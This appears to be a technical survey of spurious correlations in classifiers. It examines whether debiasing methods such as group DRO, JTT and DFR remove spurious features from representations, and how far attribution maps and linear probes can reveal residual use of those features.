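The probes are not balanced by class or gender, so the right baseline is about 57% rather than 50%. About 57% of the validation images show women, so a probe could score that much by always answering "woman". Knowing the hair colour would not raise this baseline, because women slightly outnumber men even among people who are not blond. An accuracy of 92.5% therefore reflects real information about gender. However, it is weak evidence about blond men, the group on which the ERM classifier does worst. They make up 0.9% of the validation images, so a probe could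 get every one of them wrong and lose less than a percentage point.

The other main limit is scope, since the probe results cover one dataset, one small architecture and linear probes only. Deng and colleagues do have a rougher measurement for ResNet-50 and Waterbirds. For each class they average the feature vectors separately for each value of the spurious feature, and compute

D = (1/K)·Σ_y ‖μ(y, s = 1) − μ(y, s = 0)‖² / d

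where K is the number of classes, d the number of features and μ the average feature vector of a group. Because D compares images with the same label, the correlation between label and spurious feature cannot produce it.

| Network and data | D after ERM | D after group DRO | D after JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
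| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.013 |

Group DRO leaves the groups about as far apart as ERM does, including on Waterbirds. JTT more than halves the distance each time, yet the gender probe was slightly more accurate after JTT than after ERM. This may be because D depends on the scale of the features. If all the features shrink by 30%, D falls by half but no information is lost. Deng and colleagues trained JTT with a thousand times as much weight decay (a small reduction of every weight at each step) as ERM, which could well have shrunk the features.

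### Measurements that point the other way

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) found in *Correct-N-Contrast* that JTT, an upweighting method, can change the representation substantially. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on images of handwritten digits in which each class of digit usually had its own colour. They then estimated the mutual information between features and colour, which measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about the colour. When colour correlated strongly with the label, ERM features held a lot of information about colour. JTT features held much less, but still held plenty about the digit.

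When 99.9% of the digits had their usual colour, JTT features still held more information about the colour than about the class. On Waterbirds, a two-dimensional projection of the JTT features still partly separated the images by background. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the representations of networks trained with group DRO.

They also proved a link between representation and accuracy. For images with the same label, take the average distance in feature space between groups with different values of the spurious feature, and let A be the largest such distance. Then

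worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B·L·A + sampling error

where B limits the size of the head's weights and L limits how steeply the loss can change. If the groups coincide in feature space, no head can treat them very differently.

The inequality holds in only one direction. A network can do well on its worst group whether or not its representation contains the spurious feature. In the two-feature model with balanced weights, two examples with the same label and different values of s are always at least 2 apart, yet every group has the same loss. In Zhang and colleagues' more realistic results on Waterbirds, two versions of their training method reached 88.5% and 88.9% worst-group accuracy, but the second version's features had more than a hundred times as much estimated information about the background.

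### Why the feature usually stays

The gradient of the loss explains why training has little reason to remove an unused feature. Let y be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, let h be the feature vector and w the head's weights, and let p be the predicted probability of a waterbird. The loss is −y·ln p − (1 − y)·ln(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the head's score is p − y. The score changes with h at rate w, so

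∂ℓ/∂h = (p − y)·w

If changing the background from land to water moves h in the direction u, the gradient's component in that direction is (p − y)·(w·u). Once the head ignores the background, w·u is zero and so is this component, however wrong the prediction is. The loss then doesn't push the features towards or away from encoding the background.

That covers what happens once the head has stopped using the feature. To see what happens on the way there, let the extractor in the two-feature model output (c, k·s), where k is the strength with which it passes on s. The head gives this second number the weight b, so the total weight on s is k·b. If L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that total, a training step of size η changes k by −η·b·L′ and b by −η·k·L′. The changes in k² and b² are then −2η·k·b·L′ for both, ignoring terms in η², which means that

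k² − b² stays constant

This holds for ERM, group reweighting and group DRO, since they differ only in L′. A new head normally starts with weights near zero. The table shows two extractors, one in which pretraining has already made s strong (k = 1) and one in which s starts weak (k = 0.1).

| Stage | k, strong start | b, strong start | k, weak start | b, weak start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
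| After ERM on biased data | 1.87 | 1.58 | 1.72 | 1.71 |
| After further training on balanced data | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Biased training strengthens s in both the extractor and the head until the total weight reaches 2.94. Balanced training reverses this and stops when b reaches zero, which leaves k where it was before any training. Balanced training from the outset would leave k there too. The extractor loses what it learned from the biased data but keeps what pretraining gave it. (If b started out larger than k, the extractor's k would reach zero first and the feature would disappear.)

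This may explain the conflicting measurements. Backgrounds are useful for recognising many ImageNet objects, so a pretrained network probably encodes them strongly before it is trained on Waterbirds. A small digit network trained from random weights has had no such pretraining, and JTT's second model may never learn much about colour. Noise in a real network could also hide a feature like the one in the weak-start column from a probe.

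A feature may also stay because the network has mixed it with something useful. In the previous section's example, a head cancels s by subtracting a unit with output s from one with output c + s. If the extractor dropped s from only one of the two units, the prediction would depend on the background again. Training would have to remove s from both units together, and doing so would not lower the loss.

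It is unclear how common such mixing is. Le and colleagues found units that respond to both the skin lesion and the patch. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found mostly separate units in their image networks. When they fitted one new head to predict the core feature and another to predict the spurious one, very few units had large weights in both. Mixing also seems likely for gender, which shares visual cues with other attributes. When Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO labels for wearing lipstick instead of gender, worst-group accuracy on CelebA stayed fairly close to the 86.7% they got with gender labels.

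### Where the argument fails in deep networks

The gradient (p − y)·w describes how the loss would like the features to change. Training can only change weights, and the same weights produce the features of every image. A training step on image j changes the features of image i by approximately

−η·M_ij·(p_j − y_j)·w

where the matrix M_ij describes how much the two images' features depend on the same weights. The part of this change along the background direction u is proportional to u·(M_ij·w). This can differ from zero even when w·u is zero, unless M_ij happens to be a multiple of the identity matrix or has some similar structure. Learning about birds can therefore strengthen or weaken the encoding of backgrounds by accident.

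The fall in gender information during ERM training on CelebA may be such an accident. Using gender lowers the loss on biased data, so the loss itself did not favor discarding it. The loss can explain the rise on MultiNLI, because attending to negation words lowered it on the biased data there. In principle, accidental changes could erase a feature completely, for example through neural collapse, but Hill and colleagues looked for neural collapse and did not find it, as the previous section described.

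Weight decay can also remove a feature, depending on the settings, because it shrinks weights that the loss does not maintain. For group DRO on Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues tried three main combinations of learning rate and weight decay, in runs of about 15,000 steps. The product of the two was at most 0.00001 per step, so a weight affected by nothing else would keep at least e^(−0.15), or 86%, of its size. They also tested much stronger decay, up to 0.001 per step, which at a constant learning rate would leave less than a millionth of the weight. A deep network could lose the feature faster because several layers can shrink together, though the loss would maintain weights that also carry the core feature.

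In their MultiNLI experiments, increasing weight decay at first had the opposite effect. As it rose from 0 to 3, the probe for negation words improved from 83.6% to 94.4%, while the network's own worst-group accuracy fell from 66.1% to 43.0%. Decay seems to have damaged the harder core feature first. But these ERM networks still used the negation words, so the result may not apply to a feature that group DRO has left unused.

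Qiu and colleagues provide some evidence that a network can forget a spurious feature when that feature is only weakly correlated with the label. They trained small networks from scratch on strings of +1s and −1s. The label was the product of ten entries (the core feature), and the spurious feature was the product of four others, which is easier to learn. When the spurious feature agreed with the label much more often than not, they could still decode it long after the network had learned the core feature, even with regularisation. When it agreed only about 60% of the time, it became less decodable as the network learned the core feature.

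The persistence at strong correlations is easy to mistake for evidence about debiased networks. Qiu and colleagues analyse a network whose score is the sum of a core part of size γ_c and a spurious part of size γ_s. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share q of the data, the loss is

q·ln(1 + e^(−(γ_c + γ_s))) + (1 − q)·ln(1 + e^(−(γ_c − γ_s)))

Setting its derivative with respect to γ_s to zero gives γ_s = ln(q/(1 − q)) when the network does not use the core feature (γ_c = 0). As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls towards half that value. At q = 0.9 it falls from 2.20 to about 1.10, so the feature persists because using it still helps, even when the network is already very confident. At q = 0.6 the best value falls from 0.41 to about 0.20, and on balanced data it is always zero. Balanced training is therefore closer to the case in which their networks lost the feature, although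 those networks were trained from scratch and group DRO was not tested.

Finally, the argument assumes that the head has stopped using the feature, and group DRO may not make it stop. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) altered face images to change a hair-colour classifier's output and measured how a separate gender classifier responded. For an ordinary network, the two outputs moved in opposite directions, as they would if looking male counted against "blond". After group DRO, the relationship was weaker and slightly positive. This suggests that gender still had some influence, perhaps in the other direction, although a test on 1,024 images with two imperfect classifiers cannot establish a small effect.

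In the two-feature model, the outcome changes little if the head still uses the spurious feature slightly. The gradient on the extractor's k is proportional to b, and the gradient on the head's b is proportional to k. When b is close to zero and k is not, the head therefore changes much faster than the extractor, and it stops using the feature long before the extractor loses it.

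## What can an attribution map show after debiasing?

An attribution map rates each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output, usually the score for one class, so it is evidence about what a network uses. When the head ignores the background, an accurate map of the class score is blank there, even if a probe can easily recover the background from the features.

### How the head's weights enter the map

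Class activation mapping shows the reason most directly. If A_j is unit j's activation map and the feature h_j is its average over P positions, the class score is, apart from a constant offset,

z = Σ_j w_j·h_j = (1/P)·Σ_p M(p), with M(p) = Σ_j w_j·A_j(p)

and M is the class activation map. A unit with zero weight drops out of M, whatever it detects. DFR leaves every A_j as it was, so the maps that Le and colleagues drew before and after retraining differ only through the weights.

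Grad-CAM extends this to networks with more complicated heads. It replaces w_j with the average gradient of the class score with respect to unit j's map, and it sets negative totals to zero. In ResNet-50 that gradient is w_j/P, so Grad-CAM gives the same map up to scale, without the negative part. The map depends on the head as well as the extractor. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), for example, puts two heads on one encoder and computes a separate Grad-CAM map for each.

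Input gradients go all the way back to the pixels. By the chain rule, the effect of pixel x_i on the score is

∂z/∂x_i = Σ_j w_j·∂h_j/∂x_i

The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel x_i is zero if changing the pixel moves the feature vector only in directions that don't affect the head's output. Gradient-times-input multiplies this gradient by x_i. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank baseline to the image, because the gradient at one point can be zero even where a larger change would alter the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network and divides each unit's share among its inputs.

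### Attribution in the two-feature model

In the two-feature model, z = a·c + b·s, so gradient-times-input gives a·c to the core feature and b·s to the spurious one. Both features are always −1 or +1, so on every input the spurious share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, is

|b| / (|a| + |b|)

With the head fitted to the biased data, the share is 2.94/(2.20 + 2.94), or 57%. With the balanced head it is 0%, although the extractor still outputs s, and it would remain 0% if the extractor output s ten times as strongly or not at all. A class-score map therefore cannot distinguish a dormant feature from an absent one.

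It can, however, reveal use that accuracy misses.

| Share of data with s = y | Weight on s | Spurious share of attribution | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 57% | 0% |
| 85% | 1.73 | 44% | 90% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 39% | 90% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 28% | 90% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 16% | 90% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 90% |

Worst-group accuracy changes only once, while the attribution to s falls steadily. With a leftover correlation of 80%, s still accounts for 39% of the attribution, although accuracy is 90% in every group. The network's use of s can start to lower accuracy when the inputs change.

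Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, found a similar pattern in real networks. They trained classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras, varying the share of zebra images that had a watermark in a random corner. For each network, they ranked twelve named segments, such as eyes, mane and watermark, by average LRP attribution. The watermark stood out once about 15% of the zebras had one. Accuracy with and without watermarks stayed relatively close until the share passed 25%.

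All the networks were tested on the same watermarked images, so the watermark's rise in the ranking must come from differences between the networks. However, the accuracy test was lenient. A network that relied only on the watermark scored 100% on the watermarked images, so none of the horse images can have had a watermark. Worst-group accuracy, which would include watermarked horses, might have revealed the reliance on the watermark sooner.

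### Signs, classes and missing cues

An attribution map can be correct for one class and still not show the spurious feature. For a waterbird on land under the biased head (c = +1, s = −1), the bird contributes +2.20 to the "waterbird" score and the background contributes −2.94. Grad-CAM removes negative values, so its map for "waterbird" would show only the bird. The background would appear in the map for "landbird", the class the network predicts.

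The result also depends on how we code the inputs. Let t be 1 when a patch is present and 0 when it is absent, so that s = 2t − 1. The same model is then

z = a·c + 2b·t − b

Gradient-times-input now assigns the patch 2b when it is present and zero when it is absent. The evidence from the patch's absence is now in the constant −b, which the map doesn't assign to any pixel. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, report that conventional attribution methods failed to expose patch-based shortcuts in their experiments. Their method traces a prediction to regions of particular training images, so in principle it could identify a patch that is missing from the test image.

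In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recommend computing attribution maps on inputs that contain the suspected cue, for the class associated with that cue. After debiasing, an auditor usually knows both the cue and the class. The harder problem is that a map may highlight the cue even when the network ignores it.

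### Tags that the network ignores

Adebayo and colleagues tested this on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class and trained networks on the resulting datasets. To check that a network used the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the cue's class, they called the network spurious. If fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue and class they tested, they called it normal.

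They then compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they consider 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity and above 0.75 high. In the table, the first figure is for spurious networks and the second is for normal ones, both on images with the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
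|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but also when it did not. On dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for normal networks than for spurious ones. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive signals, scored highest on both detection and false alarms. The false-alarm score matters most for a debiased network, because an auditor who sees the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that debiasing had failed.

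They also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradient over noisy copies of an image, the median was 4 for a normal network and 3 for a spurious one, whether or not participants had been warned about spurious signals. Participants clearly rejected the spurious network, with a median of 2, only when they had been warned and their explanation scored named concepts instead of pixels.

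*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal even a cue that nobody suspects. This disagreement matters more for other features the network may have learned than for the one an auditor has just tried to remove.

### Salience and cancellation

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing maps on a network trained on balanced data. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in images where a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The first kind of network clearly used the watermark, because its AUROC (the chance that it scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat) fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark was no longer correlated with the label. The AUROC of networks trained with the watermark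 on half of each class stayed at about 89%.

This difference barely showed in the maps. Five attribution methods gave pixels in the watermark area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, and about average importance when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 61% to 70% of the variation in importance across the biased and balanced networks, while the type of training explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced a similar pattern.

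Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow how prominent a structure is in the image. They also reversed the colour coding so that bright pixels had low values. The networks performed equally well, but three of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, in networks trained on biased or balanced watermarks. This is expected of gradient-times-input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value.

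Taking absolute values at every pixel before averaging may account for part of the result. Suppose one pixel shows the watermark over the animal, x₁ = c + s, and another shows it over a plain background, x₂ = s. A network that computes x₁ − x₂ = c has an output that doesn't depend on the watermark, but it uses the second pixel to subtract the watermark from the first. When c = s = 1, gradient-times-input gives the two pixels 2 and −1. Taking absolute values puts a third of the attribution on the second pixel, which contains only the watermark, whereas the signed values sum to 1, the animal's contribution.

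The map is right about the pixels, since changing x₂ alone would change the output. But the network's use of a pixel doesn't show that it uses the feature. Hinns and Martens average the signed values within a segment before taking the absolute value, so opposing contributions cancel. This may be one reason their maps tracked the watermark's role in training more closely.

Cancellation also makes class activation maps harder to interpret. If a head cancels the patch's effect by subtracting one unit from another, the map is blank over the patch only if both units respond at the same positions. If the second unit responds elsewhere, the map shows a positive area over the patch and a negative one somewhere else, even though the patch has no net effect on the score. If a patch stays bright after DFR, the head may therefore still be using it, or the contributions may cancel only when summed over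 the whole image. Looking at the map isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

In the Clark experiment, every method gave the watermark slightly more importance in the biased networks. Comparing maps over a whole dataset might therefore reveal a difference that no single map shows. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) takes this approach by dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by attribution and using permutation tests to compare the rankings across three models.

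*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that adding up maps by position works only if the cue stays in one place, and instead groups maps with similar spatial patterns. Hinns and Martens raise a related objection to spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters attribution maps to find recurring strategies. A watermark that moves between corners would probably produce several clusters. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that SpRAy also struggled with complex features and very small minority groups.

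Some explainers are trained networks, and these need updating after debiasing. *Learn to Rank* (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier with a small white circle in every training image of sunglasses, until it recognised all sunglasses images with the circle. An explainer trained on the original classifier at first highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. Its map moved towards the circle only when it was refined, for up to five steps, using the new classifier's gradients. An explainer trained before debiasing could equally go on showing a reliance that the classifier no longer has.

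### Cues that have no location

Many spurious features, such as texture, image brightness and the type of scanner, affect every pixel, including those that show the core feature. Adebayo and colleagues tested four methods on the blurred backgrounds, and all four struggled to show that the network relied on the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was.

To study brightness, Clark and colleagues measured attribution for each colour channel instead of each image location. They separated lightness from hue and saturation, then darkened half of the animal images and lightened half of the vehicle images. Networks trained on these images relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 97% on similar data to 64% when lightness was balanced. Yet for four of the five attribution methods, the importance of the lightness channel depended on how bright the test image was, regardless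 of how the network had been trained. Only deconvolution, which is related to guided backpropagation, gave different results for the biased networks.

Gender in CelebA is a mixed case because only some of its visual cues have a specific location in the image. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) found in *From Hope to Safety* that a hair-colour network treated a shirt collar as evidence against blond hair, since many dark-haired men in the dataset wear suits. An attribution map can highlight the collar, but if the collar were no longer highlighted after debiasing, that would not show that the network had stopped using the facial features that distinguish men from women.

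For such features, attributing the score to a direction in feature space makes more sense. If u is the direction in which the feature moves the feature vector, the head's sensitivity to it is w·u, wherever the cue appears in the image. Dreyer and colleagues measured sensitivity with TCAV, the concept method from the user study above. TCAV reports the share of images on which a small step along u raises the class score, so 50% would suggest no consistent effect. At the input to a linear head, w·u is the same for every image. Because TCAV counts only signs, it is therefore 100% for a weight of 2.94 and also for a weight of 0.01. The size of w·u is more informative for detecting residual use of the feature.

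In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) search for these directions without using labels for the spurious feature. They split the activations just before the head into ten concepts per class. For each misclassified image, they check which concepts a gradient step towards the right answer would add or remove. With a linear head, that step follows the head's weights, so the resulting score mainly reflects what the head uses.

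On Waterbirds, the method consistently found a concept made up mostly of background. The flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background label, compared with 0.15 for other pairs of concepts and labels. On CelebA, the corresponding figures for gender were only 0.16 and 0.12. The method was tested on biased networks and may work less well after debiasing, because it depends on errors that the spurious feature causes.

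Another option is to ignore location and compare how much each internal unit contributes to the prediction. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) clusters these scores in medical networks, and one cluster consists of samples with a pacemaker.

### Relevance on a known artefact, before and after correction

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (*Reveal to Revise*, 2023) measured how much of a network's LRP relevance fell on a known artefact before and after correcting the network. In one experiment, they added a line of text to 10% of the melanoma images in a skin lesion dataset. They then fine-tuned the last layers of three trained networks for ten epochs and tested them on images that all contained the text.

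The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with two corrections. RRR ("right for the right reasons") penalises the input gradient inside the artefact. A-ClArC adds the artefact's direction to the internal activations of every training image, so that the direction's presence no longer predicts the label. A-ClArC is more like data-level debiasing than RRR is, because it does not penalise attributions.

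| Network | Fine-tuning | Relevance on the text | Accuracy with the text on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ordinary | 76.3% | 19.1% |
| VGG-16 | RRR | 12.0% | 32.4% |
| VGG-16 | A-ClArC | 75.5% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 37.6% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 16.9% | 75.7% |
| ResNet-18 | A-ClArC | 38.4% | 45.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ordinary | 63.9% | 30.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 24.6% | 65.9% |
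| EfficientNet-B0 | A-ClArC | 65.6% | 79.4% |

Accuracy and relevance on the text can disagree in either direction. In EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC raised accuracy by 49 points while relevance on the text rose slightly. In VGG-16, RRR removed most of the relevance, but accuracy was only 32.4%, compared with 85.4% on the original images. RRR trains the network to have a small gradient on the artefact. This may reduce the relevance shown in the map even if the network still responds to a larger change, such as adding the text.

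Pahde and colleagues suggest that A-ClArC leaves relevance on the artefact because it encourages other strategies without directly penalising use of the artefact. The salience effect that Clark and colleagues found, also with LRP, could produce the same result, as could a network that detects the text in order to cancel its effect. On X-rays used to estimate bone age, A-ClArC cut relevance on similar text from 69.1% to 24.7% in EfficientNet-B0, but accuracy rose by less than five percentage points, so relevance is a poor guide to how far accuracy has recovered.

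A related method, P-ClArC, suppresses the artefact's direction while the network is running. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applied it to a network that associated rounded image corners with the class "stole". Applying it at the fourth layer removed relevance from the corners, as intended, but applying it at the tenth layer increased the relevance there.

Hinns and Martens come closest to comparing networks that differ only in their training data. They trained one network on photographs of actions in their typical settings, such as climbing on rock walls, and another on a more varied mix with some image augmentation. For the three actions they examined, the person was more important to the second network and the setting was generally less important. But background segments remained influential, and the person ranked first in only one of the six combinations of network and action.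 This is consistent with the second network still using the background, which they expected because many training images still had the typical setting, but they did not test this by changing the backgrounds.

### Mapping a probe's output instead

The same formulas can locate a feature that the head ignores. If a linear probe for the background has weights v_j, its activation map is

M_probe(p) = Σ_j v_j·A_j(p)

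The probe's map does not depend on the head's weights, so it shows where the encoded information comes from, not whether the classifier uses it. In the two-feature model, a probe for s has weights (0, 1) and gives s 100% of its attribution under every head in the earlier table, including the balanced one. If the probe's map marks the background and the class map is blank there, the feature is encoded but probably unused, though class maps can fail in several ways.

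Pahde and colleagues used this method with LRP, starting the backward pass from the product of each activation and the matching probe weight. This let them outline plasters, rulers and skin markings without drawing masks by hand. They could then cut the artefacts out and paste them onto other test images.

A probe's map can highlight the right place even when the probe's direction is wrong. Dreyer and colleagues tested this by adding an artefact to images and comparing the average change it caused in the features with each probe's weights. For three artificial artefacts, the maps looked equally good for every type of probe. However, the cosine similarity between the weights and the average change, which is 1 for identical directions, was above 0.9 for a probe based on correlations and below 0.6 for the usual regression probes.

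For example, suppose one unit outputs c + s and another outputs c, where c represents the bird and s the background. A regression probe recovers s by subtracting the second output from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Changing s moves the features along (1, 0), and the cosine similarity between these two directions is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Because the probe also uses the second unit, its attribution map can mark the bird even though the probe predicts the background. The correlation-based probe weights each unit by its covariance with s. On balanced data, this gives the direction (1, 0), which matches how s moves the features.

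## What can a probe of the representation establish?

An auditor can fit a linear probe for the background by logistic regression on frozen features, as with a DFR head, but with the background as the target instead of the bird. The auditor then reports the probe's accuracy on held-out images.

High probe accuracy means that a weighted sum of the features, with the probe's weights v, predicts the background. It does not show that the network's head uses the background, because the head's weights w are not involved in fitting the probe. A probe can even reach high accuracy when the features contain no information about the background.

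### A probe that uses only the bird

Suppose the features encode the type of bird perfectly but don't encode the background. A probe trained to predict the background can then do no better than answer "water" for waterbirds and "land" for landbirds. On the Waterbirds training set, this is correct for 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95% (3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water). Always answering "land" would be correct for 74%. An auditor who knew only these two percentages would wrongly conclude that the features encode the background well.

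Even with equal numbers of land and water images, a probe can predict the background from the type of bird with an average accuracy of 92%, because this is correct for 98% of land images and 85% of water images. Probing only landbirds prevents the probe from using bird type, but 95% of landbirds are on land, so always predicting land is correct 95% of the time. The auditor has to use equal numbers of land and water images within each type of bird.

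| Images used for the probe | Accuracy of the bird-only rule | Accuracy of always answering "land" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 95% | 74% |
| Equal numbers of land and water images | 92% | 50% |
| Landbirds only | 95% | 95% |
| Landbirds only, half on each background | 50% | 50% |
| All four groups equal in size | 50% | 50% |

Worst-group accuracy gives similar protection, because the bird-only rule gets every image in the two minority groups wrong. Izmailov and colleagues measured 91% accuracy in their probe's worst group, so that accuracy cannot come from the bird.

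In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained a language model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, while trying to keep a probe from detecting negation words. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at a floor above 50%, which tracked how often negation and contradiction agreed in the data. This would happen even if the features held no trace of negation itself, because features that predict contradiction also predict negation. Reaching the floor also does not show that the trace is gone.

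### Correlated features that the probe does not need

A probe can also use the bird even when the background alone would give perfect accuracy. Kumar and colleagues proved this for max-margin probes, which choose the boundary farthest from the nearest example. It happens when the correlated feature also separates the two values of the property among the examples nearest to the ideal boundary. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same boundary as a max-margin probe after long training if the data are separable.

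Take four kinds of image, where the sign of the first number gives the background and its size gives how clear the background is.

| Image | Background feature | Bird feature |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, faint water | +1 | +1 |
| Landbird, clear water | +3 | −1 |
| Landbird, faint land | −1 | −1 |
| Waterbird, clear land | −3 | +1 |

A probe that uses only the first number, the background, is always right, and the nearest images are at distance 1 from its boundary. Weighting both numbers equally increases that distance to 1.41, which is (1 + 1)/√2 for the faint backgrounds and (3 − 1)/√2 for the clear ones. This is the largest possible margin, so a probe trained to maximize the margin weights the bird as heavily as the background, even though the bird adds no accuracy.

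Kumar and colleagues propose training a clean probe only on examples with the same value of the main label, because a constant feature cannot help to predict anything. On Waterbirds, an auditor would fit one probe to landbirds and another to waterbirds, with balanced backgrounds in each group.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe may memorise its answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a 2018 language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had one random tag. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising individual words and memorising the tag for each.

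A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's real and control scores, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

Selectivity can also change which representation looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

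*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control accuracy may not come from the probe alone, since a representation can encode what the control task needs, such as the identity of each word. Its prompting method scored 74.5% on a similar control task and would rank worst by selectivity among the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

An auditor of a debiased classifier cannot conclude from high selectivity that a representation encodes a property when that property is correlated with another one, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that it does. If each Waterbirds image got a random background label, the bird would not predict it, and the control accuracy would stay near the majority rate of 74%. The bird-only probe would then appear to have a selectivity of 21 points.

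A better control shuffles the background labels among images of the same type of bird. The shuffled labels still agree with the bird 95% of the time, so the bird-only probe scores 95% on them too, and its selectivity is zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models. Its probes predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning make an intervention succeed, and states from early in the chain do so more often. To check that the probes detect more than position, the paper shuffles labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

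### Baselines from other networks

A probe can accurately measure how much information about a spurious feature a network encodes without showing where that information came from. Running the same probe on the pretrained network, before any training on the task, shows how much was already present. A network with random weights is a useful second baseline, because random layers can pass on much of the input.

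The tense experiment in the first section traced most of the encoded information to pretrained word vectors. Ravichander and colleagues then removed that source by starting from random word vectors, and again trained networks on sentence pairs in which one property never varied. In one type of network, a probe recovered tense with 63.1% accuracy, against 63.8% when tense had varied in training. For whether the subject was singular or plural, the figures were 69.1% and 68.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks encoded both properties a little, even without pretrained vectors and when neither property was useful for the task.

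An experiment with artificial strings gave the same result. Networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings had the letter c inserted at random. A probe detected the c well above chance, although it was unrelated to the correct answer. Networks with fewer units encoded the c less and did the task about as well. Spare capacity may therefore be enough for a network to encode an irrelevant feature.

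### How easily a probe can extract the feature

Two representations can give the same probe accuracy even though the feature is much harder to find in one of them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this difficulty as the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who already has the representations. Fewer bits mean that a probe learns the feature from fewer examples or predicts it more confidently.

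In the online version of this measure, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. A two-valued label in the first block costs one bit. The sender then fits a probe to the labels sent so far, uses it to encode the next block, and refits it after each block. If n₁ is the size of the first block and p_i is the probability that the current probe gave to the right value for image i, the total is

L = n₁ − Σ_(i > n₁) log₂ p_i

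Compression is the number of labels divided by L. Suppose there are 1,000 images, and the sender refits the probe after 100, 200 and 400 of them. For an easily extracted feature, the later blocks might take 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits per image, which makes L = 100 + 20 + 20 + 60 = 200 and the compression 5. A feature that takes longer to learn might need 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 bits per image, for a total of 350 and a compression of 2.9. The final probes are equally good, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal the difference.

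Description length does not solve the problem of correlated features, so the auditor still has to balance the data. On the Waterbirds training set, a probe that predicts the background using only the type of bird can approach 0.29 bits per image, a compression of about 3.5, even if the features do not encode the background itself.

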